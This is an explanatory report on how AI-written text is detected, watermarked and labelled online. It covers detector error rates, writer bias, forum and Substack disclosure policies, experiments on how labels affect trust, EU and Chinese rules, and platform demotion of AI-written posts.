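Detectors do best on long, wholly AI-generated English text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Each detector missed at most 2 of the 297 passages that a model wrote from a plain request, but they missed 10% to 18% when the model imitated a particular author's style, and about a quarter or more when it did so in scientific writing. The true false positive rate for Pangram and GPTZero could still be as high as 0.6%, because 495 passages are too few to measure very low error rates.

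Results also depend on how the tester sets the threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with matching passages by four AI models. When they tuned each detector's threshold to each genre, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of the AI passages in every genre. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 for all genres, it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages. Pangram missed 1% to 3% at that threshold and flagged no human passages.

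Very short posts are harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of product reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews. It still missed at most 7% of the AI-written reviews and blog posts, while GPTZero missed up to 20%, depending on the model and genre.

Visokay and colleagues provide the best comparison of detectors across languages and degrees of editing. The second and third rows include figures for Pangram 4, a commercial version, which are calculated from the overlaps between detectors that they report.

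| Test | Free Pangram model | Binoculars | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human web pages wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| Fully AI-generated English caught | 72% | 73% | 87% |
| English texts co-written with a model caught | 94% | 34% | 93% |
| AI text in other languages caught | 36% | 15% | 71% |

The first row covers only English pages for the two free detectors, but pages in all languages for Pangram 4. The free Pangram model caught more co-written texts than fully AI-generated ones, probably because the fully generated texts came largely from models of around 2023, while the co-written ones came from current models, which wrote a median of 77% of each text. The texts in other languages also came from older models.

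*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), written by the tool's developers, gives a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%. The independent test also found a very low false positive rate, but its miss rate on English text was far higher, at 13%. The choice of texts probably explains much of the difference, so the developers' figure may not apply to every kind of writing.

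Detectors also differ in how much AI involvement they flag. The Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of the co-written texts in which a model had produced less than a quarter of the words. Binoculars missed more than half of the texts in which a model had produced over three quarters of the words. In their newspaper study, Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's for 98% of the articles labelled human but only 78% of those labelled AI.

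Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags if they work in different ways. Only 0.3% of 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022 were flagged by both the free Pangram model and Binoculars, about what chance would produce if their errors were unrelated. Requiring agreement also means missing more AI text, since only 58% of the fully AI-generated English was flagged by both. Two detectors from the same developer protect less against missed text because they tend to miss the same texts.

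### When most flags are right, and when they aren't

As earlier examples showed, flags are less reliable where AI text is rare. With *p* as the share of posts written with AI, and *s* and *r* again standing for the sensitivity and the false positive rate,

share of flags that are wrong = *r*(1 − *p*) / (*sp* + *r*(1 − *p*))

Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and run it on 10,000 posts from each of two forums:

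| | Forum with 24% AI posts | Forum with 2% AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts | 2,400 | 200 |
| AI posts flagged | 2,160 | 180 |
| Human posts flagged | 76 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | About 3% | About 35% |

If a moderator on the second forum removed every flagged post, about a third of the removals would be mistakes. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, that forum would have one wrong flag instead of 98. At the free Pangram model's rate of 4.5%, it would have 441, and 71% of all flags would be wrong. A site should therefore measure the false positive rate on its own older posts. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a site first decide how many false accusations it will accept, then set the threshold to match.

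Prolific writers face a higher risk than these figures suggest. If each post has a 1% chance of a false flag, someone who writes 200 posts has an 87% chance of at least one. If the chance per post is 0.01%, the overall chance falls to 2%. This assumes that errors are independent from post to post, but someone whose natural style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly.

### Who gets wrongly flagged?

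Concern about bias began with a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven detectors in the study wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

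The likely cause was predictable wording. People with a smaller vocabulary use more common words, which lowers perplexity. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. However, the two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' native language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) argues that subject matter and a field's conventions can also raise detector scores, so it compares original and language-edited versions of the same texts.

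Newer detectors have probably reduced the bias against non-native English writers. Pangram doesn't use perplexity, though Epoch AI reports that GPTZero still does. Turnitin, which sells detection to universities, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, but many forum posts are that short. Emi and Spero reported no bias against non-native speakers in 2024, but Pangram lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, so some errors evidently remained. The company also says this version wrongly flags slightly more human text that has been through Google Translate.

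All these claims come from companies that sell detectors. Neither Epoch AI nor Jabarian and Imas report results by the writer's native language. The best independent evidence is indirect. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of the 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and non-native speakers must have written many of the English ones. If they wrote even 1,000 of the pages, the detector flagged at most 0.2% of their work. The problem is far smaller than in 2023, but this evidence doesn't show that native and non-native writers now face equal risk, particularly in short posts.

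There is very little evidence on how often detectors wrongly flag neurodivergent writers, such as autistic people. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. Straight Arrow News' *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* mentions a 2025 study in which a detector flagged neurodivergent writers more often than others. That detector was built for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Jabarian and Imas tested a detector of the same type and found that it wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. The 2025 result is a reason to test current detectors on neurodivergent writers, but it is weak evidence of how those detectors would perform.

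### How a watermark works

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, hides a pattern in word choices that hardly matter. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a model that has written "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, the randomness comes from a secret key combined with the last few words. Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude.

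In a simplified version of SynthID-Text, the software uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate token a score of 0 or 1 that looks random. It draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. The full version runs several rounds of these contests for each token.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time, the two draws give the same word, which has a 1/2 chance of scoring 1. The other half, they give different words, and the chance that at least one scores 1 is 3/4. The chosen word therefore scores 1 with probability

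1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8

compared with 1/2 in ordinary text. The scores change with the preceding words, so over many sentences each word still appears as often as it would have. Anthropic says that Google DeepMind tested this on live users of Gemini, its chatbot, and found no significant difference in their ratings.

Someone with the key can test a text, without the original request, by recalculating the scores and counting the matches, meaning the words that scored 1. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with 7 matches out of 8 for watermarked text and 4 out of 8 for ordinary text. But ordinary text would get at least 7 out of 8 by chance about once in 28 tries, so a reliable test needs many more choices. With the 5/8 pattern, 320 choices give about 200 matches in watermarked text and 160 in ordinary text. Only about one human text in 200,000 would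 reach 200.

This calculation shows the main advantage of a watermark over a detector. The key holder can work out the false positive rate in advance, and the rate shouldn't depend on the writer's style, because the key's scores are unrelated to how simple or formal the words are.

Short posts are a problem for watermarks too. OpenAI's watermark test catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words) at a target false positive rate of 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). At that length, the test is no more accurate than a mediocre detector. Search Engine Journal notes that the EU's code of practice on marking AI content doesn't require watermarks on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens. Comments in the discussion experiment were, on average, far shorter than that.

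Watermarks are also weak where the wording leaves no choice. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the key cannot affect the next word. Factual passages therefore carry a weaker watermark than chatty ones, even though invented details can harm readers most there. Text that a model has only proofread carries little or no watermark, because nearly all the words are still the author's. A model's translation carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original without help, because the model chose every word. Axios points out that a press release drafted by a person could be marked as AI because someone had used Claude to translate it.

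Rewriting AI-generated text can make it harder to detect and can weaken its watermark. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since it could come from another company's model or from one that doesn't add watermarks. By late 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for its current models and many older ones. Google already marks most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age.

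Most readers can't check these marks themselves. Anthropic offers its test only to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, news media and researchers. OpenAI plans to offer its test to researchers first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Each company has its own key, so a forum that wanted to check a post would need access to every company's test.

### Signed records and writing logs

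A provenance record shows where something came from, and a digital signature protects the record. Software reduces the content to a short fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and whether the content has changed since. Camera makers and photo editors use an open standard for this called C2PA, and Anthropic attaches C2PA records to image files that Claude produces.

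Such records suit files better than posts. They are stored in a file's metadata, so they are lost when someone copies a paragraph into a forum. OpenAI warns that uploads, downloads and changes of format can remove them even from images. A forum could store a signature next to each post instead, but changing a single comma would invalidate it, and a reader couldn't use it to verify an excerpt. A signature also doesn't prove that a claim of authorship is true, because a person can sign "I wrote this myself" under text from a chatbot.

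A log of the writing process offers more direct evidence. An editing program records each insertion, deletion and paste with its time, so a reader can see whether a post was pasted in all at once or written over forty minutes. Freelancer.com's records of how long applicants spent editing AI drafts are a simple version of such a log.

A log is most useful to a writer who wants to answer a false accusation. It shows that someone typed the words, but not that they thought of them. It also exposes abandoned drafts and working hours, and it works badly for people who dictate or write first on paper. If logs became normal, honest writers without one might come under suspicion. Logs seem to have no independent error rates comparable to those for detectors, so it's unclear how much readers should trust them.

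### Who has to cooperate

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Nobody involved in writing the text | The wording resembles a model's |
| Watermark | The model's developer, both to mark text and to let others test it | That developer's model probably wrote or heavily edited the text |
| Signed record | Whoever signs, and every site that passes the text on | The signer made this statement, and the text hasn't changed since |
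| Writing log | The author and their editing software | Someone entered the text in this way |

A forum flooded with posts from unattended AI programs has little choice but to use a detector, since the people running those programs won't supply logs or choose a model that watermarks its text. No detector score can completely clear someone accused of using AI, but a log made while they were writing may help. Watermarks are most useful for long, unedited text from a major company's model. Good detectors already catch such text, but watermarks add a known false positive rate, which matters most when a false accusation would do serious harm.

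### What a flag can't show

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told CJR that the company is "detecting whether something is an android or a human". That description fits a post from an unattended program, but not an essay that a writer and a model passed back and forth. Detector percentages can also mislead in such mixed cases. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) stresses that they are outputs of the detector, not established shares of AI-generated text. The trials it describes used Pangram 4.1, which, according to its documentation, is not meant to judge AI translations.

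No method can show who had the ideas, did the research or checked the facts. The commenter on the EA Forum's policy was right that a chatbot's faulty research will pass detection if a person writes it up, while a report that a model drafts from a specialist's month-long investigation will probably fail. According to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. Even a perfect detector could show only whether a model had chosen the words, and the judges would still have to decide how much that matters in a story they had already thought the best.

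These tools also don't measure quality. If the boiler owner has a model turn the story of the expansion vessel into smooth paragraphs, a detector may flag the answer even though it is correct and useful. The detector will pass another member's mistaken advice to replace the boiler, typed from memory, which could cost the reader thousands of pounds.

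## Do labels and disclosures help readers?

Labels disclose AI use that readers mostly can't detect themselves, but in experiments they do little to help people tell good text from bad. An "AI-generated" label lowers trust in true statements as well as false ones, and readers trust writers who admit to using AI less than those who use it without saying so. Labels work better for readers who only want to know whose words they are reading. In 2026, three sites that publish long posts introduced very different ways to show readers this.

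### Three sites, three kinds of label

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has the strictest rule. Until March 2026, it asked anyone who wrote with a model to spend at least a minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified, and avoid the typical AI assistant style. The moderators admit in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that the last condition amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on newcomers and "very inconsistently" on everyone else.

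Members may now post model-written text if they put it in a marked block with the model's name at the top. The rule covers text that a model wrote and a person edited, or that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Lightly edited text needs no block, and neither does research done with a model's help if the person writes it up without borrowing the model's phrases. A detector scans everything outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The moderators lowered that threshold and extended automatic rejection to established members.

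The EA Forum at first trusted authors to disclose AI use in a note at the top of their posts. Some declared too much and others too little. One reader complained about having to read a disclaimer before so many essays, and thought a warning box in the editor had scared people into declaring even copy-editing. Since 3 July 2026, the forum has used a detector to assign the labels. The labels show broad bands instead of exact scores so that they don't depend on the detector being completely accurate. Authors can check their label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds.

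Substack, a newsletter platform, shows information about AI use only when a reader asks for it. Readers can scan posts, comments and short notes of more than 100 words published after 21 July 2026 (Axios, *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans*, 2026). They pick the scan from a menu on the post and get a percentage (McPhee, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, 2026). Writers can add a "How I make this" statement, which Substack displays whenever someone scans their work.

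| | LessWrong | EA Forum | Substack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the label | The author, with a detector as a check | A detector | A detector, when a reader asks |
| What readers see | A block around the model's text | "Partly", "mostly" or "~entirely" AI-written, or nothing | A percentage and the writer's statement |
| What an author can do about a mistake | Ask the moderators | Ask the moderators | Report the scan, remove it or switch scanning off |
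| Penalty for high scores | Rejection, if the text is unmarked | None from the label itself | None in what the site recommends |

Only LessWrong's design shows which passages came from a model. This matters when a post mixes a first-hand account with a generated summary, since a reader can trust the first and check the second. But many readers didn't notice the marked blocks, which differ from ordinary text mainly in their typeface. Some thought only the sentence naming the model was AI-written, and people who follow the site through a feed reader may see no marking at all. A moderator replied that the design is subtle on purpose, so that curious readers can find the information without others being distracted. Gwern's website once marked editors' insertions in the same way, with a sans-serif typeface within serif text, but stopped because even Gwern often missed the difference.

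Substack's scan avoids cluttering the page, but it helps only readers who already suspect something. Most people can't recognise AI text, so they may not think to scan the posts that contain it. Writers can also switch scanning off, which can itself make readers suspect AI. In a hypothetical group of 100 newsletters, 80 are written without AI and 20 with it. If 5% of the first group and half of the second switch scanning off, 10 of the 14 unscannable newsletters use AI. Readers who see the notice that detection is unavailable would have good reason to suspect AI, but they would also suspect the four writers who don't use it and switched scanning off on principle.

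### Why the writer's own words might matter

LessWrong's moderators drew on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay by a member of the site. The essay begins with an obvious objection to caring about authorship, which is that readers see the same words whether a person wrote them or generated them with an LLM, so their origin shouldn't matter.

TsviBT replies that readers use a text to learn about the person behind it, because they can't check most of what people tell them, such as a personal story, an expert's judgement or how sure someone feels. They have to decide whether to believe the person. People who make a claim in their own name imply that they believe it for good reasons, and they risk their reputation if it's wrong. Readers learn over time whom to trust on which subjects, and can ask the writer questions when something is unclear.

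Readers can also trace a person's claim to its origin. If Bob and Carol both warn you that Alice is dishonest, you seem to have two witnesses, until you learn that both heard it from Eve. Readers can't trace a claim in a model's text this way, and the person who posted the text may not know why the claim is there.

In the boiler owner's reply, for example, a model had turned "was not leak, was expansion vessel gone flat" into a "thorough investigation". If another member asks which tests the owner ran, the owner can't explain the phrase, because it doesn't describe anything they did. They could have defended the smaller claim in their original reply.

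TsviBT also holds that a language model has no thoughts for its words to express. LessWrong's moderators don't rely on this premise. Their objection requires only that the poster didn't produce the text. They compare the problem to plagiarism, which misleads readers about what the poster believes as well as who deserves credit. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this narrower argument, since AI rewriting made unsure writers sound much more confident and they usually left the AI version unchanged. Readers therefore got a false impression of how sure the writers were, which they can't check.

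The argument is much weaker for claims that readers can verify. Working code is equally useful whoever wrote it, and so is a statistic with a link to its source. TsviBT still concludes that generated text is hardly ever worth posting. In TsviBT's view, people shouldn't post surprising text they haven't investigated, and if they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. They also have no reason to post text that contains nothing surprising.

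The second and third steps don't always hold. Someone who has spent a month on a subject may still write poor English, and readers in blind tests rated AI-assisted paragraphs as far clearer and more informative than the writers' own. TsviBT would rather read the clumsy version because it shows how the writer thinks. That preference makes sense when people are developing ideas together, but less so when someone needs to fix their heating. The third step can fail because a fact that doesn't surprise a plumber may be what a customer needs to know.

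TsviBT says in the essay that the objection weakens the more a person changes the model's text, which makes it hard to draw a line between text that needs a label and text that doesn't.

### Co-written text has no clean boundary

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, often dictates a full draft, has Google's Gemini model turn the recording into a post in Nanda's style, and then edits the result. Nanda thought the new rule would have required putting several widely read posts into AI blocks, which readers might skip as slop. A reader in the same discussion objected more generally that good writing by a person and a model together almost never divides into human blocks and AI blocks.

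The moderators answered that Nanda's posts were fine. They hadn't had dictation in mind, and all four posts Nanda listed scored zero on their detector. The case exposed a gap between the written rule, which depends on how someone produced the text, and the detector used to apply it, which can measure only how the text reads. Two authors could work in the same way and get different results because the model's style survived in only one of their posts. The policy leaves this to judgement, and defines "substantially" edited as "We'll know it when we see it."

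Nanda suggested that authors instead declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. They would still risk their reputation and answer questions, which is what TsviBT wants from testimony. People already do this when they sign a statement that a colleague drafted. One moderator agreed that Nanda's standard was roughly right but didn't trust authors to apply it. In the moderator's experience, people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they stand behind text that a model has edited, and established members make this mistake too, though less often than newcomers.

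Another member's experience partly supports the moderator. The member dictated two thirds of a long series, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and at first saw nothing wrong with them. On rereading, the member found them basically useless and replaced nearly every sentence by hand. The member mostly blamed the dictation, which hadn't explained the ideas carefully enough. The case therefore shows how easily people overrate a smooth draft, but it doesn't show that Claude distorted what was dictated.

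The disagreement is therefore largely about how well people check words they didn't choose. Readers learn more from a declaration of responsibility than from a label about wording if most writers check carefully, but otherwise the declaration will appear above a lot of text that nobody has properly considered. This happened on the EA Forum, where people who submitted low-effort AI posts claimed to have edited them substantially. As a compromise, LessWrong lets writers who have heavily edited a post ask a moderator to look at it before publication, and the moderator may allow them to leave out the blocks. This takes moderators' time, so it would be hard to do on a site with millions of posts.

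### Where the words came from and whether they're right

A label about wording gives readers little information about the research behind a post, and one commenter on the EA Forum objected to labels for that reason. Another member replied that readers can judge an argument by reading it, and votes will sort good arguments from bad ones, but readers can't see whose words they are reading, so a label should provide that information. This member wanted to know mainly because they valued human contact and a variety of voices, and accepted that someone who didn't care about those things could reasonably disagree.

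The reply works for arguments but less well for facts, because readers often can't tell from a post whether its author checked the sources. A LessWrong reader said that knowing whether a model did the research mattered far more than knowing whether it chose the words. The reader proposed flagging unverified facts that came from a model, which the current rule doesn't require.

The same discussion includes a case of this kind, involving a post on solar storms that LessWrong's moderators had featured. Its author had used a model for research. A reader later showed the post to an expert and reported that most of its plasma physics was wrong. A moderator conceded that it had more errors than they would have liked, but still tentatively thought its main claim was sound and that critics were wrong to focus on the use of AI. A label based on wording wouldn't have warned readers about errors in the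 physics, however many there were.

Substack's statements can give readers some of the information that a score leaves out. One writer explains that English is not their first language and that AI "shapes the prose, never the substance". Another dictates for 10 to 15 minutes, then works on drafts with a model, and tells readers that a scan would be right to flag the result. Readers learn from both statements who supplied the ideas. Sam Illingworth, a professor quoted in 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, likes the statements for this reason but dislikes the scores, which he says start from suspicion and leave no room for dialogue. Monica Hebert, a 70-year-old who writes with AI, objects that the scan can't show "who had the original thought".

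Writers can make false statements about how they used AI. Showing a statement next to the result of an AI-detection scan helps a little, because a high score casts doubt on a claim to have used no AI. But no score can show whether every idea is the writer's own.

### What a label does to trust

Experiments can isolate the effect of a label by showing people the same text with different information about its author. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins asked people to read a short message in favour of remote work by someone called JT. Some read it as a social media post and others as a work email in a more formal style. The researchers then told them that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to refine it, or that an AI tool had written it without JT's help or oversight. The 547 people in the main analysis rated, from 1 to 7, how trustworthy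 JT was and how likely they were to use the information in forming their own opinion.

| What readers learned | Trust, social post | Trust, work email | Would use it, social post | Would use it, work email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it alone | 5.59 | 5.53 | 5.20 | 5.55 |
| JT used AI to refine it | 4.80 | 5.38 | 4.74 | 5.46 |
| AI wrote it without oversight | 4.15 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 4.23 |

On social media, disclosing some help from AI lowered trust by 0.79 points. In the work email, the drop was only 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance. Readers may accept AI as an ordinary office tool but expect people to write their own personal posts.

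Some of this loss of trust is reasonable. The trust questions were about whether JT seemed honest, sincere and reliable, and a message that JT neither wrote nor checked is poor evidence of any of these. People's lower willingness to use the information is harder to defend, because the reasons for remote work were the same in every version. But that drop was clearly larger than chance only when AI had written the whole text. When JT had only used AI to refine the text, people were about as willing to use the information as when JT had written it alone.

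The study covered only one topic, and its description of the fully AI-written version was harsher than a typical label because it said that nobody had checked the text. The study also excluded people who failed to remember who had written the message, and far more of them had read an AI version than a human-written one, but the results were the same with everyone included.

The participants didn't expect to react this way. They rated the importance of AI disclosures in general at 5.40 out of 7, and said that seeing one would leave their opinion of a text about the same (4.17, where 4 is neutral). Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, because people want writers to disclose AI use but rate them lower when they do.

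This gives writers a reason to stay silent. If *q* is the chance that readers find out about undisclosed AI use, and *c* is the trust a writer loses when they do, then disclosure on social media pays only when

*q* × *c* > 0.79

If writers lose 2 points when caught hiding AI use, disclosing it is the better strategy only when the chance of being caught is above 40%. Readers seldom catch anyone on their own, so a voluntary system will tend to penalise honest writers. The EA Forum's automatic labels take away the choice of whether to disclose, and a Substack scan makes hiding AI use riskier. Both need a detector that rarely makes mistakes, because a writer who is wrongly labelled is penalised without having used AI.

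### True headlines with an AI label

The effect is smaller for short factual text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to people in the United States and Britain. Labelling AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.12 points on a 6-point scale (95% interval 0.04 to 0.20). Willingness to share them fell by 0.10 points, but this drop could be due to chance.

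The label lowered ratings for both true and false headlines, whether people or AI had written them. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant a machine had done everything without supervision. A label that covers both an unsupervised program and a journalist who used a model to shorten a headline will therefore mislead people about the journalist. The EA Forum's bands specify the amount of AI text more precisely, but they don't show whether anyone checked it.

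Labels seem to affect how accurate readers think a text is more than how they respond to it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects on readers' interest in the information, support for the argument and general worry about misinformation. Readers may therefore doubt a labeled text's accuracy and still agree with it, which is a mixed result for anyone who hopes labels will protect people from AI-written persuasion.

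The wording of the label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of labels in social media feeds, reviews earlier experiments that compared labels about a post's origin with labels about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that disclosed only AI origin barely changed people's intention to engage with a post. Warnings about harm did more to discourage sharing. The study also describes an experiment in which detailed notes on how a newsroom used and supervised AI led readers to check sources more often but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers had said they preferred detail.

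### Sorting good posts from bad

To find out whether a label improves judgement, one can measure how much better people rate true statements than false ones:

discernment = average accuracy rating of true statements − average accuracy rating of false statements

Suppose a label lowers the rating of every headline that carries it by 0.12 points. If equal shares of true and false headlines carry it, both averages fall by the same amount and discernment doesn't change. Readers become more sceptical but no better at spotting errors. The label helps only if false headlines carry it more often. If it appears on 60% of false headlines and 20% of true ones, the false average falls by 0.072 points and the true average by 0.024. Discernment rises by 0.048 points, or about 1% of the length of the scale.

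Labels can also make judgement worse by changing how people read unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which people saw claims illustrated with AI-generated or human-made pictures. Labelling the AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe the false claims shown with them, but also less likely to believe the true ones. It also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures. The effect may differ for text, but a forum reader could easily make the same mistake and assume that someone has checked the facts in an unlabelled post.

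Readers who are short of time can skip posts with an AI label. Suppose a site has 100 posts, 40 of them labelled, and 12 of the labelled posts and 30 of the others are good. A reader who picks ten posts at random will find 4.2 good ones on average, while one who picks ten unlabelled posts will find 5. The second reader finds almost one more good post but never sees the 12 good labelled ones. If labelled posts were as good as the rest, skipping them would gain nothing, and their authors would lose readers.

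Whether readers benefit from skipping labelled posts therefore depends on the site, and LessWrong readers report mixed experiences. One said that even moderately AI-assisted posts had always turned out to be a waste of time. Another said that co-written posts by Jan Kulveit, a regular author, had stayed as useful as before and become more frequent. Readers who skip labelled posts would do well to make exceptions for authors they trust, since an author's reputation is more informative than the label.

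None of these three sites has published a comparison of what readers gained before and after the labels appeared. The EA Forum, for instance, could test the labels' effect by hiding them from a random half of readers and asking both halves which posts had been worth their time.

### What the law requires for text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. Developers must make sure that software can recognise their systems' output, including text, as AI-generated. Many of the watermarks described in the previous section exist because of this duty. It doesn't apply where a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied or its meaning. Proofreading the boiler owner's reply would be exempt, but generating 300 words from the owner's notes would not.

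The duty to tell readers is much narrower. It applies only to AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Readers must get a clear notice no later than when they first see the text, so a disclosure at the end is too late. No notice is needed if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises in fighting crime are also exempt. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as "deployers", so it doesn't require ordinary forum members to label their posts.

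The editorial exception is close to Nanda's proposal. It depends on whether somebody has checked the text and takes responsibility for it, whereas the LessWrong and EA Forum rules depend on who chose the words. A newspaper can publish an article written entirely by a model, with no notice, if an editor reviews it and the paper takes responsibility. The same article would need a marked block on LessWrong. The exception spares careful publishers a label that readers would probably misunderstand. But readers can't see how thorough the review was, and an editor who glances at 50 articles a day may also claim the exception.

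These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that July gave developers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market, but it didn't postpone the duty to tell readers. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet both duties, though its measures don't include watermarks for very short free-form text. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

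China's rules cover much more everyday posting. Since 1 September 2025, chatbots, writing assistants and similar services have had to put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of the text they generate, or near it in the interface. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must give them a way to do so.

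Chinese platforms must check posts for AI-generated content themselves, and the wording of the notice depends on the evidence. If the metadata identifies a post as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user has declared AI use, the label says that the post may be AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content. This system conveys uncertainty better than a single label would. But text loses its metadata when it is copied, so the strongest evidence will often be missing for written posts.

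The Chinese rules have no general exception for text that an editor has reviewed. A user can ask a service to leave out the visible notice, but the service must first explain the user's duty to label the text and must keep a record for at least six months. The user still has to declare the text when posting it. Readers in China should therefore see more labels than readers in Europe, including on carefully checked text. More labels will not necessarily improve readers' judgement, given how people in the experiments responded to labels on true headlines.

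Platforms' labeling rules often exclude text. On 2 December 2026, Facebook and Instagram announced that they would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI-generated images, video and audio (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). People who post such material can restore its reach by adding the label or asking for a review. Earlier guidance from their owner, Meta, required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images. The new rule targets material that could pass for a recording of real events, so a Facebook post written entirely by a model still doesn't need a label.

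## What happens when platforms demote or ban AI-written posts?

When platforms demote or ban AI-written posts, readers probably see fewer of them, but it's much less clear that readers see better posts instead. LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that views of what it classes as AI slop had fallen by 40% within weeks. LinkedIn uses its own software to classify this content, so the figure doesn't show how much empty text people still read. Wikipedia's volunteers went further and banned most model-written text from English articles in March 2026, after reports about it had begun to overwhelm them.

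In spring 2025, Gao and colleagues searched the policies, help pages and official blogs of 40 popular social media platforms. Just over two thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they handled AI content. The rest relied on their general rules.

### Rules about origin and rules about quality

A platform can ban text based on its origin, because a model wrote it, or based on its quality, because it is generic, empty or mass-produced. On the repair forum, a strict origin rule would remove the boiler owner's polished reply and keep the mistaken advice to buy a new boiler. A quality rule would keep the polished reply and remove the mistaken advice, but only if someone could tell which reply was good.

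Suppose a forum has 100 AI-written posts, of which 30 are useful, and 100 human-written ones, of which 50 are useful. A perfectly enforced ban on AI-written posts leaves 50 useful posts out of 100. A quality filter that catches 70% of the useless posts and wrongly removes 10% of the useful ones leaves 72 useful posts out of 108, which is both a larger number and a larger share. But if the filter catches only 40% of the useless posts and removes 20% of the useful ones, it leaves 64 useful posts out of 136. Readers then have more useful posts than under the ban but must look through more useless ones to find them.

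Platforms also have to choose between removing a post and reducing its reach, which means leaving it up but no longer recommending it to people who don't follow the author. Removal suits an encyclopedia, where readers expect every page to be reliable. Reducing reach suits a feed, and a wrong decision does less harm because the author's followers can still read the post.

| Platform | What the rule targets | What happens to the text |
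|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Generic or automated posts | Reduced reach |
| English Wikipedia | Model-written article text, with exceptions | Removal |
| Stack Overflow | Model-written answers | Removal |
| Google Search | Pages mass-produced to gain rankings | Lower ranking or removal from results |
| Reddit | Spam across the site; other rules vary by community | Mostly removal |

### LinkedIn's filter for generic posts

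A rule that demotes or bans posts for being AI-written would affect a very large share of LinkedIn posts. Pangram classed 41% of the platform's longer posts as fully AI-generated, and Originality.ai judged that 81% of 5,000 public posts from July 2026 showed more than moderate AI use. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn disputes the detection companies' results but has not shared comparable figures.

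In May 2026 LinkedIn announced that it would stop recommending generic posts, including recycled "thought leadership" and posts built on stock phrasing such as "it's not X, it's Y". Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* reports that an author's connections and followers can still see these posts. LinkedIn accepts posts written with AI help if they contain original ideas or encourage meaningful conversation.

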